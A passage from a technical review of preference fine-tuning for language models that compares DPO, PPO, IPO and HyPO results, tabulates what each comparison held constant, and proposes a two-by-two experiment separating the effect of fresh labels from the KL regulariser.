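Imitating the best responses produced nearly all of DPO's gain on UltraFeedback. Fresh samples and the penalty on them added at most 1.8 points. Lanchantin and colleagues' much larger gain came from runs in which both responses in each pair were fresh samples judged by a reward model. The contrast suggests that fresh samples help most when something distinguishes the good ones from the bad, although the models and datasets differ and Pan and colleagues' main results do not include KL.

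Pan and colleagues' result also qualifies an argument in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), which groups on-policy sampling with the *negative gradient* (the push against rejected responses) because both can make an objective *mode-seeking*. A mode-seeking objective concentrates probability on some good responses, whereas imitation spreads it over everything in the data. A negative gradient on the policy's own samples can have that effect only if the rejected samples are worse than average. Pan and colleagues didn't select the rejected samples for being worse, and their result was close to imitation.

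Mixing in a small share of the model's own responses helped ordinary DPO. With a 10% share, used as rejected responses, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5% to 39.4% when the preferred responses were excellent, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. With excellent preferred responses, the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by about two points.

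### Varying the penalty and the labels separately

The comparisons differ in what they kept constant, which limits the ingredient that each can test.

| Comparison | What changed | What stayed the same | KL reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO and PPO on SafeRLHF | Loss, responses, source of scores, tuning | Starting model, β | No |
| PPO with and without a penalty | β | Loss, reward | No |
| DPO, IPO and SLiC | Loss, β, model size | Stored pairs | Yes |
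| DPO and HyPO | KL term on fresh samples | Stored pairs, labels, β | Yes |
| Offline and online IPO | Responses, labels, effect of the regulariser | Loss | Yes |
| Offline and online DPO on chat | Age of the responses, effect of the regulariser | Loss, β, reference, reward model | No |
| DPO and IS-DPO | Weight on each pair | Stored pairs, labels, reference | Yes |
| DPO on responses of different quality | Preferred or rejected responses | Loss, starting model | Not in the main results |

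PRO is based on splitting the DPO loss into a label term and a regulariser that needs no labels. Researchers could run a cleaner test by computing these two parts on different responses.

| | Regulariser on stored responses | Regulariser on fresh responses |
|---|---|---|
| **Labels on stored responses** | Ordinary DPO | Similar to HyPO |
| **Labels on fresh responses** | New information without new restraint | Online DPO |

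The penalty would explain the gain if results improved mainly from left to right, and the new labels would explain it if they improved mainly from top to bottom. The combination at the bottom left would need short runs or small steps, because its label term can fall without limit on responses that the regulariser doesn't affect. All four runs would also need labels from the same reward model and a comparison at equal KL, so that no method scored better merely because it ended closer to the reference model.
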